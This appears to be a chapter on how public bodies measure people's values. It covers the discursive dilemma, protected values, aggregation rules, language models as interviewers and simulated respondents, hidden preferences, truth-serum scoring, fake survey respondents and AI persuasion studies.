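| Third of the assembly | Right to decide? | Safeguards work? | Allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
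| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In this example of the discursive dilemma, every member is consistent, but the assembly has accepted both premises and rejected the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, proved that no voting rule gives consistent results for every set of consistent members while counting the members equally and treating all the statements in the same way.

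List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that the problem disappears if the members can be lined up so that, on every statement, everyone who accepts it stands on one side and everyone who rejects it stands on the other. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is always in the majority, so the majority's judgments match hers and are consistent if hers are. The three groups in the table can't be lined up this way.

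The assembly can vote only on the premises and deduce the conclusion, but then it will recommend a law that two thirds of its members oppose. Or it can vote only on the conclusion and give no reasons. In the first case, the assembly in a sense holds a view that goes beyond a list of its members' views, since it has a procedure, accepts the result and can act on it. Survey respondents have not agreed on a procedure, so an analyst who reports what "society" values from their answers is using the analyst's own.

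### Values people refuse to trade

All these methods assume that people will weigh one thing against another. The American psychologist Philip Tetlock studies values that people say they won't trade. He calls a value sacred if a community treats it as so important that its members should not compare it with ordinary goods such as money. Other researchers call these protected values.

For *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues recruited 127 students from political groups ranging from libertarians to Marxists. The students judged ordinary transactions, such as buying a house, and others that most people find objectionable, such as buying votes, body parts or the right to adopt an orphan. On a scale from 1 to 7, outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary transactions and 4.48 for the others. Libertarians were hardly annoyed by either kind, so the values people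 protect differ between groups in the same society.

In a second experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on equipment and salaries. Participants were most outraged (5.71) when he thought for a long time and chose the equipment and salaries. Even when he saved the boy, they objected to his weighing a child's life against money. Outrage averaged 3.43 if he had found the decision difficult, compared with 1.51 if he had found it easy. But when he had to choose which of two boys would get the only available liver, participants expected him to agonize and preferred him to take his time.

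An interviewer who asks how much money a life is worth is therefore asking respondents to do what made the director look bad. Some will refuse to answer, and others will say whatever ends the conversation. The time trade-off that NICE uses is less likely to offend people because it doesn't mention money.

These experiments measured reactions to stories, and Tetlock and colleagues warn that people's actual choices may contradict their claim to give something infinite weight. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often accept such a trade after someone describes it as routine, or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. For example, the director could say that the $1 million would pay for nurses who would save other children. If that is true, people who change their minds have learned something about the choice. But if the director is only making spending on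 salaries sound more acceptable, their first refusal may be better evidence of what they value.

Analysts have no good number to assign when a respondent refuses to trade something away. If one respondent gives a forest infinite value, the average is infinite regardless of the other answers. Analysts therefore usually leave such people out or count them as zero, which makes the people who care most look as if they have no opinion or don't care. It is more accurate to report how many people refused and what they refused to trade.

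### What each kind of record keeps

| Form of record | What it preserves | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Average | A single number for use in calculations | Disagreement, and people who refuse to trade |
| Distribution | How many people gave each answer | Which answers the same people gave to other questions |
| Ranking | The order of priorities | How far apart the options are |
| Table of trade-offs | How much of one thing people would give up for another | People's reasons, and limits they won't cross |
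| Written principles | Reasons and limits | How much weight each principle has when two conflict |

The values of minorities are the easiest to lose in an average. Suppose 98 people rate the importance of step-free access to stations at 2 out of 10, and two wheelchair users rate it at 10. The average is 2.16, close to the 2 it would be without the wheelchair users. A distribution shows the two 10s, but readers won't know who gave them unless the researchers report wheelchair users' answers separately. A survey of 1,000 people might include only 20 wheelchair users, so researchers would have to interview more of them to get a reliable figure.

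Separate distributions also don't show how many people hold a particular combination of values. If two thirds of an assembly accept a right to decide and two thirds trust the safeguards, the share who do both could be anything from one third to two thirds. Similarly, when members approve written principles one at a time, each can win a majority even if few people accept the whole list. Some researchers have proposed a moral graph that records which values people consider wiser than others in particular situations.

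The official deciding about the pain drug needs trade-offs for her calculation, principles to explain her decision, and the distribution of people's answers to see who disagrees. If she also publishes each person's answers without names, her critics can combine them by a different rule and see whether her decision would change.

### Is there a public will to know?

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), the American political scientist William Riker concluded from Arrow's theorem and related results that elections cannot discover the will of the people. The same votes can produce different winners under different fair rules, and when majority preferences form a cycle, the winner may depend on who set the agenda. Riker still valued elections because they let voters remove bad rulers.

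Mackie and others reply that cycles are rare. If three people rank three options at random, only 12 of the 216 (6 × 6 × 6) possible combinations produce a cycle, or 5.6 per cent. Real voters' rankings are usually more alike than random ones, for instance because most voters place the candidates on a scale from left to right.

But cycles are easy to produce when people vote on how to share something. Suppose three groups of equal size divide £90 million, and each cares only about its own share. An equal split loses to giving groups 1 and 2 £45 million each. That loses to £60 million for group 2 and £30 million for group 3, which in turn loses to £30 million for group 1 and £60 million for group 3. Two of the groups can always gain by taking money from the third. Setting a health budget partly involves dividing money between groups in this way, although most people also care about patients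 in other groups.

Riker's argument doesn't depend entirely on cycles. The ten households' preferences contain no cycle, yet the project passes under one rule and fails under another. He is right that in such cases there is no further fact about which result the households want as a group.

Some facts about what the households want are true under any rule: nine would pay $10 and one would pay $910. The rules also often agree. If every household would pay at least $60, the project would pass both the cost-benefit test and the vote, and it would be reasonable to say that the households want it. An official can therefore treat rules for combining values as she would treat methods of asking, and say that the public prefers an option if it wins under every defensible rule. When the rules disagree, as they do about the pain drug among her 100 respondents, she should report that ninety people think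 an extra year of life is worth 2 pain-free years and ten think it is worth 200, and defend her choice of rule as her own.

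## Language models as interviewers and predictors

Long interviews are a good way to learn people's reasons, but a public body can afford only a few. Researchers have begun to give some of the work to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. A model can interview people and record what they value, draft a statement that a divided group can accept, or predict people's answers without asking them. Success at one of these tasks is no evidence of success at the others. Many published results come from models that developers have since replaced with much stronger ones.

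### What AI developers mean by values

Companies that build chatbots also want to know what people value so that their products can behave accordingly, an aim they call alignment. A common training method is to show a paid rater two replies to the same question and record which she thinks is better. This captures her preference but not her reasons for it.

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, although 90 per cent treated them as measurable. They also found that 82 per cent used preferences in place of values, and 91 per cent did not specify whose values they meant.

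These percentages are rough. Two people read each paper, and they agreed only 75 per cent of the time on whether it defined values. If each reader had said no to a random 79 per cent of papers, they would still have agreed 67 per cent of the time. Smart and colleagues also collected papers that cited four well-known ones, most of which were about training models on human feedback, so methods based on preferences were likely to dominate the sample. Still, the review suggests that many researchers in this field measure values without first defining them.

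### From a conversation to a moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed a method that starts by defining a value, following Charles Taylor, as a criterion that a person uses in choosing and that is not merely a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses a value.

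Five hundred people who resembled the American population in age, sex and political affiliation took part in a trial of Moral Graph Elicitation. Each participant picked one of three questions that a chatbot might receive: one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a ten-year-old who refused to do his homework, and one from somebody asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January had used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what a chatbot should consider when replying. If someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule protected, when the participant had last acted on it, or what a person they admired would pay attention to.

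GPT-4 used the answers to write a values card, with a title, a short summary and a list of what the participant attends to. Someone who began by defending religious authority might end up with a card about helping the girl find people in her life with more experience. Participants could edit the card, and 97 per cent of them arrived at one they were satisfied with. The list makes a card more specific than a word like "honesty", since one honest person may attend to how strong her evidence is and another to whether her words match what she feels.

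Klingefjord and colleagues connected the cards by having GPT-4 write stories about imaginary people who move from living by one value to living by another. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. The researchers count a person as wiser if the new value makes the old one unnecessary in that situation, either by clarifying what mattered about it or by balancing it with other concerns. When most participants agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new. For example, participants thought it wiser to help people put their own understanding into words than to give them a list of viewpoints. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows.

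Klingefjord and colleagues ranked the values with PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. Suppose participants judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. D gets credit for beating A and also some of the credit that A earned from B, although nobody compared D with B. As votes came in, this method raised the rank of a value called Informed Autonomy, the most common one among people who had had or considered an abortion. A direct count of votes lowered its rank slightly. They see this as a sign that the method finds expertise, but the evidence comes from only one value, which came up in only about 13 of the 60 conversations with such people.

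PageRank also assumes that judgements of wisdom don't form circles. The graph contained only one small circle, but its 100 arrows cover at most 100 of the 3,570 possible pairs of values, so contradictions had little chance to appear.

### What the 89.1 per cent shows

In a survey afterwards, 89.1 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process. The researchers counted a 4 or 5 on a five-point scale as agreement. They also showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought their value's position was fair.

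People evidently liked the process and recognized themselves in the cards. But the choice blindness experiments showed that people also recognize themselves in answers they never gave. Researchers could test the cards the same way, by secretly changing an item on some of them or swapping the cards of two people who picked the same question. If 80 per cent still felt well represented, the original figure would be weak evidence that the cards are accurate. Interviewing the same people again a month later would show whether the method produces similar cards each time.

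The figure also leaves out everyone who did not take part. *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that such collective efforts can fall short of democratic legitimacy even when they draw on more than the developers' own values.

The votes on wisdom are harder to trust than the cards. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have voted yes because the story was well told. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They could test for it by showing half of the participants an equally persuasive story about the opposite change.

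Participants also endorsed cards written for a different question about as often as cards written for their own (38.3 and 38.2 per cent). Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that the values carry over to new situations. But most cards may sound sensible in any situation, in which case the graph gives less guidance about particular situations than its detail suggests. A moral graph could give the official with the pain drug principles and their order of priority in a given situation, but not the number of pain-free years that an extra year of life is worth.

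### Values inferred from chats and blogs

A model can also look for values in conversations about other things. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people in their twenties chat for about a month with "Day", a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and behaved like a curious friend. Each participant sent an average of 159 messages, about work, food, games and worries. A language model then used the transcripts to predict each person's answers to Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire, and the researchers compared the predictions with the person's own answers.

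Averaged across 19 values, the two scores on a six-point scale matched exactly 30 per cent of the time and were within one point 64 per cent of the time. Random guesses would match one time in six and come within a point at most half the time. The chats contained some information about people's values, but not enough for a reliable portrait. When participants compared the two profiles without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 thought the one from their own answers represented them better.

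The model sometimes wrongly rated a value as unimportant because the participant had not mentioned it. One man rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, for example, but the model gave it a 2. After reading the model's explanation, he said that the model was right and that he just didn't think about the subject. He may have learned something about himself, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded him to give up a value he held. By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, which shows that they found the tool convincing but not that it was accurate.

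Participants also rated replies that a model had written in their name. On a scale where 100 per cent means "very much like me", replies based on the chats averaged 77 per cent and replies based only on the person's questionnaire scores averaged 73 per cent. The questionnaire, which takes about 20 minutes, was therefore nearly as useful for this task as a month of conversation.

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for scoring people's values from text they have already written. GPT-3.5 Turbo first breaks the text into short statements that reveal how the writer sees things. A version of Llama-3-8B trained for the purpose then estimates whether each statement is relevant to a given value and whether the statement supports or opposes that value. If the model puts the probability of support at 0.8 and of opposition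 at 0.1, the statement scores 0.7. The writer's score for a value is the average over the relevant statements. If no statement is relevant, the value gets no score, so a writer who doesn't mention a value isn't treated as indifferent to it.

The trained model correctly classified 91.5 per cent of 200 test statements as supporting or opposing a value, compared with 87.5 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence from 791 real blogs is less convincing. Individual statements agreed with the writer's overall score 86.6 per cent of the time, but some agreement was inevitable because the overall score is the average of the scores for those same statements. Ye and colleagues also compared their scores with those from an older method that counts words associated with each value. Scores for the same broad value correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09. These correlations are in the expected direction, as Ye and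 colleagues point out, but even a correlation of 0.09 means that one set of scores accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in the other, so at least one method must be a poor measure of the bloggers' values.

### Drafting common ground

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) used a language model as a mediator. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. It consists of two specially trained versions of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla model.

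About five people each write a paragraph in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One version of Chinchilla drafts many statements for the group, and the other predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule then combines the predicted rankings without letting nearly identical drafts split the vote. The members rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner, again in private. The machine uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, which the members also rank.

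To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random to be the mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Since the mediators were not professionals and neither side revised its statement in response to criticism, the result shows only that the machine wrote slightly better first drafts than trained amateurs did.

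Criticism improved the machine's statements. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised version 64 to 68 per cent of the time. They also ranked revisions higher when the machine had been given their criticisms than when it had not, so they weren't just favouring the later version.

Members' opinions moved closer together during these sessions, but not when people only read one another's views. Tessler and colleagues found the same in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of British residents. But people can agree on a statement for different reasons. A group might accept that 16-year-olds should vote if schools teach more about politics, some because they care about equality and others because they want informed voters.

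Support for the majority's position rose during the sessions, although the revised statements took up the minority's criticisms. Some people in the minority may have found good reasons to change their minds, while others may have given way to what looked like the group's view. The researchers measured opinions right after the discussions, and in the Dallas deliberative poll most changes had faded within ten months.

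There has been little research on how well language models support deliberation, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The results would be more credible if a team with no connection to Google DeepMind repeated the experiment with professional mediators and questioned participants again months later.

### Simulated respondents

A researcher can also survey a language model instead of people. She tells the model to answer as, say, a 70-year-old woman from rural Ohio who goes to church every week, asks a survey question, and repeats this with a thousand other descriptions. In an early test, published in 2023, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 descriptions of real participants in American election surveys. Its predictions of how they had voted were close to the votes they had reported. But the descriptions included each person's party and ideology, and most Americans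 could have guessed the vote from those two facts.

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model much richer descriptions of people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans about their lives for about two hours each. GPT-4o then read each transcript and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, as that person. Its answers matched the person's own about 69 per cent of the time. When the people themselves retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated about 81 per cent of their answers. The researchers divided the first figure by the second and reported an accuracy of 85 per cent. This is reasonable, since no model can be expected to predict people better than they repeat themselves, but the model still got nearly a third of the answers wrong. Its accuracy also differed less between racial and ideological groups when it had the interviews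 than when it had only demographic descriptions.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the question. González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas (2025), in *Emulating Public Opinion*, simulated 1,482 people whom a Chilean institute had interviewed in 2024. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick performed about equally well. They got over 90 per cent of answers right on some questions about trust in institutions, but did worse on other questions, such as those about the state of the economy. They were most accurate for people aged 45 to 59.

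High accuracy is easy to achieve when nearly everyone agrees. If 92 people in 100 distrust political parties, a model that predicts distrust for everyone is right 92 per cent of the time but wrong about all eight people who trust them.

Simulated answers also tend to be too alike, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. James Bisbee and colleagues found in 2024 that ChatGPT's answers were close on average to those in an American survey but varied less. Its answers also changed with small differences in wording, and they changed over three months even when the wording stayed the same.

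Lost variation could mislead the official about her 100 respondents. A model that always gave the most likely answer would predict that all of them thought an extra year of life was worth 2 pain-free years. The median would still be correct, but the mean would fall from 21.8 to 2 because the predictions would leave out the ten answers of 200.

Training a language model on real answers can improve its predictions. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained Socrates-Qwen-14B on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. In studies left out of the training data, its answers matched the spread of human answers 36 per cent better than the original model's did.

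### Predicting experiments

Researchers can also run experiments on simulated respondents. They show one message to some respondents and a different message to the others, and the difference between the two groups' average answers is the predicted effect. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, applied this method to 70 American survey experiments using GPT-4. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85.

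*Nature* published a later version of the study in 2026, covering 469 effects and almost 120,000 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. It also did well on studies that were not yet public when its training data ended, so its accuracy did not come only from memorized results. Its predictions were less strongly correlated with the results in a second collection of 15 very large experiments, though expert forecasters' correlations were similar.

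The economist Steve Bickley points out that GPT-4 predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Predictions can be this far off and still correlate highly with the real effects. If three leaflets raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and the model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. An official could safely use these predictions to choose the best leaflet, but not to decide whether it is worth printing. The researchers also found some differences in accuracy that favoured white and Republican samples. Combined forecasts from GPT-4 and people were more accurate than either alone.

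### Predicting answers and learning values

Even if a model predicted every survey answer perfectly, its predictions would be no more valid as a measure of values than the answers themselves, because they would reproduce the survey's faults. The model would predict, for example, that students with high social security numbers offer more for a keyboard, and that people who like to seem kind rate compassion highly.

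Predicting the average answer is also easier than learning what one person values. A model might correctly predict that most women of a certain age with back pain want to stay in their own homes. It would miss the one who changed her mind after her mother's last years in a care home, unless she had told someone. A model may also predict the average correctly for the wrong reasons, and could then fail when circumstances change. If a new treatment or a scandal has changed people's opinions since the model was trained, researchers can only find out by asking them. Companies can also change or withdraw their models without notice, as Bickley notes, which makes it hard for outsiders to check a result.

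Simulated respondents can still be useful for testing a questionnaire before real people see it and for supplementing the human answers in a survey. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka call simulated answers an unreliable substitute for human ones and study ways of combining the two.

In a simple version of this idea, the official asks 500 people to rate the importance of pain relief from 1 to 10. She has a model predict their answers and those of 10,000 others. If the 500 people's answers average 5.2 and the model's predictions for them average 6.0, she subtracts 0.8 from its average for the 10,000. This works only if the model makes similar errors for both sets of people, so she should choose the 500 at random. She would also need extra interviews with small groups, such as wheelchair users, to measure the model's error for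 them.

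## False answers, fake respondents and influence on opinion

The official can correct a model's predictions with 500 interviews only if the 500 people are real and tell her the truth. Some respondents hide views that might embarrass them, and others exaggerate to get the result they want. A company could fill in her survey under invented names, or pay for a campaign to change people's minds the week before the survey starts.

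### Views that people hide

People tend to give interviewers the answer that makes a good impression, a habit psychologists call social desirability. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described a broader habit, preference falsification. People misstate their preferences to neighbours and colleagues as well as interviewers, because they would lose friends, a job or their freedom if they told the truth. When enough people do this, a hated government can look popular until shortly before it falls.

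Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that respondents distort an answer only when four conditions all hold. They have somebody in mind, such as the interviewer, a spouse or the police. They believe this person could learn their answer, think they know which answer the person prefers, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. Researchers can often remove the second condition by making sure nobody can learn an individual's answer.

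A list experiment estimates how many people hold a view they may not want to admit. Suppose the view is that the health service should spend less on patients over 80. Researchers show half of a random sample four ordinary statements about health care and ask how many they agree with, but not which. The other half see the same four statements and the sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, the difference of 0.3 suggests that 30 per cent of people hold the view. The method assumes that people count honestly and that the fifth statement doesn't change their reaction to the other four. It also doesn't hide the view of anybody who agrees with all five.

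After Kenya's 2007 election, researchers used a list experiment to ask about vote buying. Roughly a fifth of respondents had taken money from a party or politician, and about as many admitted it when asked directly. But the share who had voted for someone because of the money was clearly higher in the list experiment than in direct answers. People seem to have been more ashamed of selling their vote than of taking the money.

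List experiments are imprecise, because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement and the other statements add random variation. With 2,000 people, Blair and colleagues calculate a typical standard error of 4.1 percentage points, compared with 1.1 for a direct question. A list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question put to 2,000. It is still the better choice if direct answers are distorted enough. *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)* puts the break-even point at a distortion of 5.6 points for a sample of 1,000 and 3.9 points for 2,000.

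Distortions are often small. Blair and colleagues compared 264 list experiments with direct questions and found that the results typically differed by less than 10 points. Respondents overstated their support for authoritarian governments by about 14 points in studies where researchers had expected this, but answers about gays and lesbians showed no clear distortion. Many scholars also told Blair and colleagues about list experiments that had "not found anything" and were therefore never published. For most questions about values, a confidential direct question to a large sample is probably the better choice. List experiments also cannot reveal opinions that respondents have never formed, for example about deep-water corals.

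### What Saudi men thought other men thought

If people hide their views from one another, they may all misjudge what the others value. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area. In an anonymous questionnaire, 87 per cent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in their session had agreed, with a reward for accuracy, and about three quarters guessed too low.

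The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Each man then chose between a gift card and registering his wife with a job-matching service. Among men who had heard the number, 32 per cent chose the service, compared with 23 per cent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 per cent of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 per cent of the others. The study was too small to show whether more wives had found work.

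In a separate experiment, a survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by telephone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20 per cent more pay. Only 18 per cent chose the malls, but a further 15 per cent did so if the company first told them how many men supported women's work.

The men might have told the researchers what they thought foreigners wanted to hear. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 men nationally and put the question to half of them in a list experiment. Estimated support was 80 per cent from the list and 82 per cent from the direct question, so there was little sign that the men had given false answers. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely reproduced the underestimation, but the pattern differed for questions about how women's work affects family life.

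Saying that women should be allowed to work is a weak commitment, and only 4 per cent of the men in the national survey had a wife working outside the home. Still, many of them acted differently once they knew what their neighbours thought. They could not check the figure the researchers gave them, so a false figure might have had the same effect. A government that controls what people believe about public opinion could therefore change their behaviour.

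### Answers meant to change the result

Other respondents have nothing to hide but want to influence a decision. Suppose five members of a committee vote on what to fund, and ties go to the pain drug. Two vote for the drug and two for the mental health clinic. The fifth likes the cancer treatment best, then the clinic, then the drug. If she votes honestly, the drug wins the tie. If she votes for the clinic, it wins three to two, which she prefers.

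In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that under any rule for picking a single winner from people's rankings, a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying about their ranking, provided that at least three options can win and no one person always decides. The theorem doesn't cover rules that leave the result partly to chance, such as drawing one ballot at random.

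A designer can still make lying pointless in special cases. When there are only two options, nobody gains by voting for the one she likes less. The yes-or-no votes in payment surveys use the same idea. Taking the median can also make lying pointless when people are choosing an amount. Suppose five people want to spend £10 million, £20 million, £30 million, £40 million and £50 million respectively on pain clinics, and each prefers amounts closer to their own. If the official takes the average, the last person can raise it from £30 million to £40 million by claiming to want £100 million. The median stays at £30 million whatever she claims above that. She could move it only by naming less than £30 million, which would lower it further from the amount she wants.

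One person's lie rarely changes the result of a large survey, and choosing a useful lie requires knowing roughly how others will answer. A patients' group that tells 10,000 members what to say is a greater danger.

### Paying for honesty

Prizes for accuracy work when researchers can check the answers, as in Riyadh. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honesty when nobody can check, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Respondents answer a question and also predict how many people will give each answer. They earn points if their own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted:

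score = log(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose 40 per cent of respondents put pain relief ahead of a longer life, but the average prediction was 25 per cent. Each respondent who gave that answer earns log(40 ÷ 25) = log 1.6, or about 0.47 using natural logarithms. An answer exactly as common as predicted earns log 1 = 0. Respondents also earn points for accurate predictions.

Prelec argued that people who want to score well should give their own opinion, because they should expect it to score best. A woman who puts pain relief first can count herself as one piece of evidence that people do, and may predict that 40 per cent agree with her. Those who put longer life first lack that evidence and may predict that only 18 per cent put pain relief first. She can foresee that they will underestimate how common her view is, so she expects it to be more common than the average prediction,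 which is about 25 per cent here (Prelec's formula uses a geometric average). By the same reasoning, people who put longer life first expect their own answer to do best.

The argument holds only if the sample is large and its members start with the same beliefs about the population, and differ in their predictions only because of their own opinions. Someone who knows her views are unusual doesn't fit this description. Each person must also expect the others to be honest, and the reward must be worth more than anything they could gain by lying. A few pounds won't stop a patient from lying if she hopes it will get the pain drug funded.

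In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tested the method by asking more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices. They told some of them that the truth serum would score their answers for honesty, and that higher scores would increase a donation to charity. In that group 1.7 per cent admitted to falsifying data, compared with 0.6 per cent of the rest. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, since few people would falsely confess to fraud. But respondents may have become more honest because they were told that honesty would increase the donation, and the formula itself may have made no difference. Lehmann (2024) reviewed the many successors to Prelec's method and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and use.

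### Respondents who do not exist

Truth serums do not help if the respondents are fake. Suppose 480 of 1,000 people support a policy. Adding 41 fake supporters gives it a majority of 521 out of 1,041.

An open consultation can attract millions of fake comments. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecommunications, asked for comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign financed by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, using real people's names without their consent. A 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names. An agency that reads comments for their arguments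 can tolerate fakes better than one that counts comments, because repeating an argument does not make it more persuasive.

Survey researchers have long used attention checks, questions with an obvious right answer, to catch careless people and simple programs online. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported in 2025 that an AI system he built passed 99.8 per cent of standard checks in 6,000 trials. He calls this a "potentially existential threat" to online surveys in his abstract, reproduced in the District of Columbia Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025). 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reports his estimate that 10 to 52 fake answers would have reversed the predicted outcome of seven major national polls before the 2024 American election. Each fake answer would have cost about five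 cents, whereas a human respondent typically earns $1.50.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argued that Westwood had overstated the danger. His system could complete a survey when given the link, but he did not test whether it could join a commercial panel, build up a believable history there and go undetected for months. They also complained that he had withheld his code, so nobody could verify his results. Withholding it is understandable, since others could misuse it, but it makes the findings less credible. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, a company that sells access to survey respondents, and another used to advise it.

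### How many are there?

Estimates of actual contamination vary widely. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* describes a test of 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, 11 to 16 per cent of respondents appeared to be automated, compared with 1 per cent or less on every other platform. The suspicious answers looked more like those of older kinds of bot than those of language models. Careless and dishonest humans did several times more damage to the data than automated respondents did.

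Prolific paid for that study and supplied the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that in a trial the detector identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it to them.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, by another group of researchers, reports higher figures from its own tests. Between 6 and 41 per cent of participants on seven platforms failed these tests for AI, compared with 2.4 per cent of people whom the researchers tested in person. If the tests catch every AI system and wrongly flag 2.4 per cent of humans on every platform, about 4 per cent of participants were fake on the platform with the lowest failure rate and about 40 per cent on the one with the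 highest. Robinson, in *The Bots Have Arrived*, writes that CloudResearch has detected fully autonomous agents trying to complete its surveys. CloudResearch and Prolific both sell access to respondents, so CloudResearch has a commercial interest in appearing vigilant and Prolific has one in appearing to have few fakes.

Researchers can also mistake suspicious human responses for those of bots. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* suggested that bots were present in one of its datasets, but the researchers later accepted a critic's argument that their evidence could not establish this.

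There is better evidence that real people let chatbots write their answers. One laboratory saw clear signs of this in up to 45 per cent of submissions, according to *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025). Some respondents had pasted in remarks about not experiencing confusion as humans do. This may harm research on values more than a few bots would, because a real respondent passes every identity check, but the reasons she gives may be the chatbot's.

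### What the defences cost and whom they exclude

| Defence | Cost | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Attention checks | Very low | People who read poorly or tire easily |
| Recording how people type | Low | People who dictate or use assistive software |
| A panel that tracks its members over time | Moderate | People who are offline or never join panels |
| Identity documents | Moderate | People without papers, or afraid to show them |
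| Invitations by post to random addresses | High | People without a fixed address |
| Interviews at home | Very high | People in care homes, and those who won't let strangers in |

A cheap sample can become expensive if researchers have to discard much of it. In the study that Prolific funded, panels that recruit and manage their own members charged more per answer but cost the least per answer of acceptable quality. For a decision as important as a national value set, the official should probably start from random addresses and pay for some home interviews with people who don't respond online.

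Some of these defences make people less honest, because a respondent who has just shown her passport or is being interviewed at home has more reason to hide an unpopular view. The official can reduce this risk by having one organization check identities and give each person a random code, and another collect the answers under that code. Neither organization then knows who said what unless they share their records.

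### Changing minds before measuring them

Someone who wants a particular survey result could also persuade the real respondents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 online conversations. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, shifted people 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did. AI systems shifted people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies did better than the AI average.

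In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21 pence, compared with an unrelated chat.

The machines' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a partner was making things up.

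When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The participants had also agreed to talk for pay, while most voters would ignore a stranger who wanted to discuss policy for 15 minutes. But a campaign that ends the day before a survey could still influence the results, because its effect would need to last only a day.

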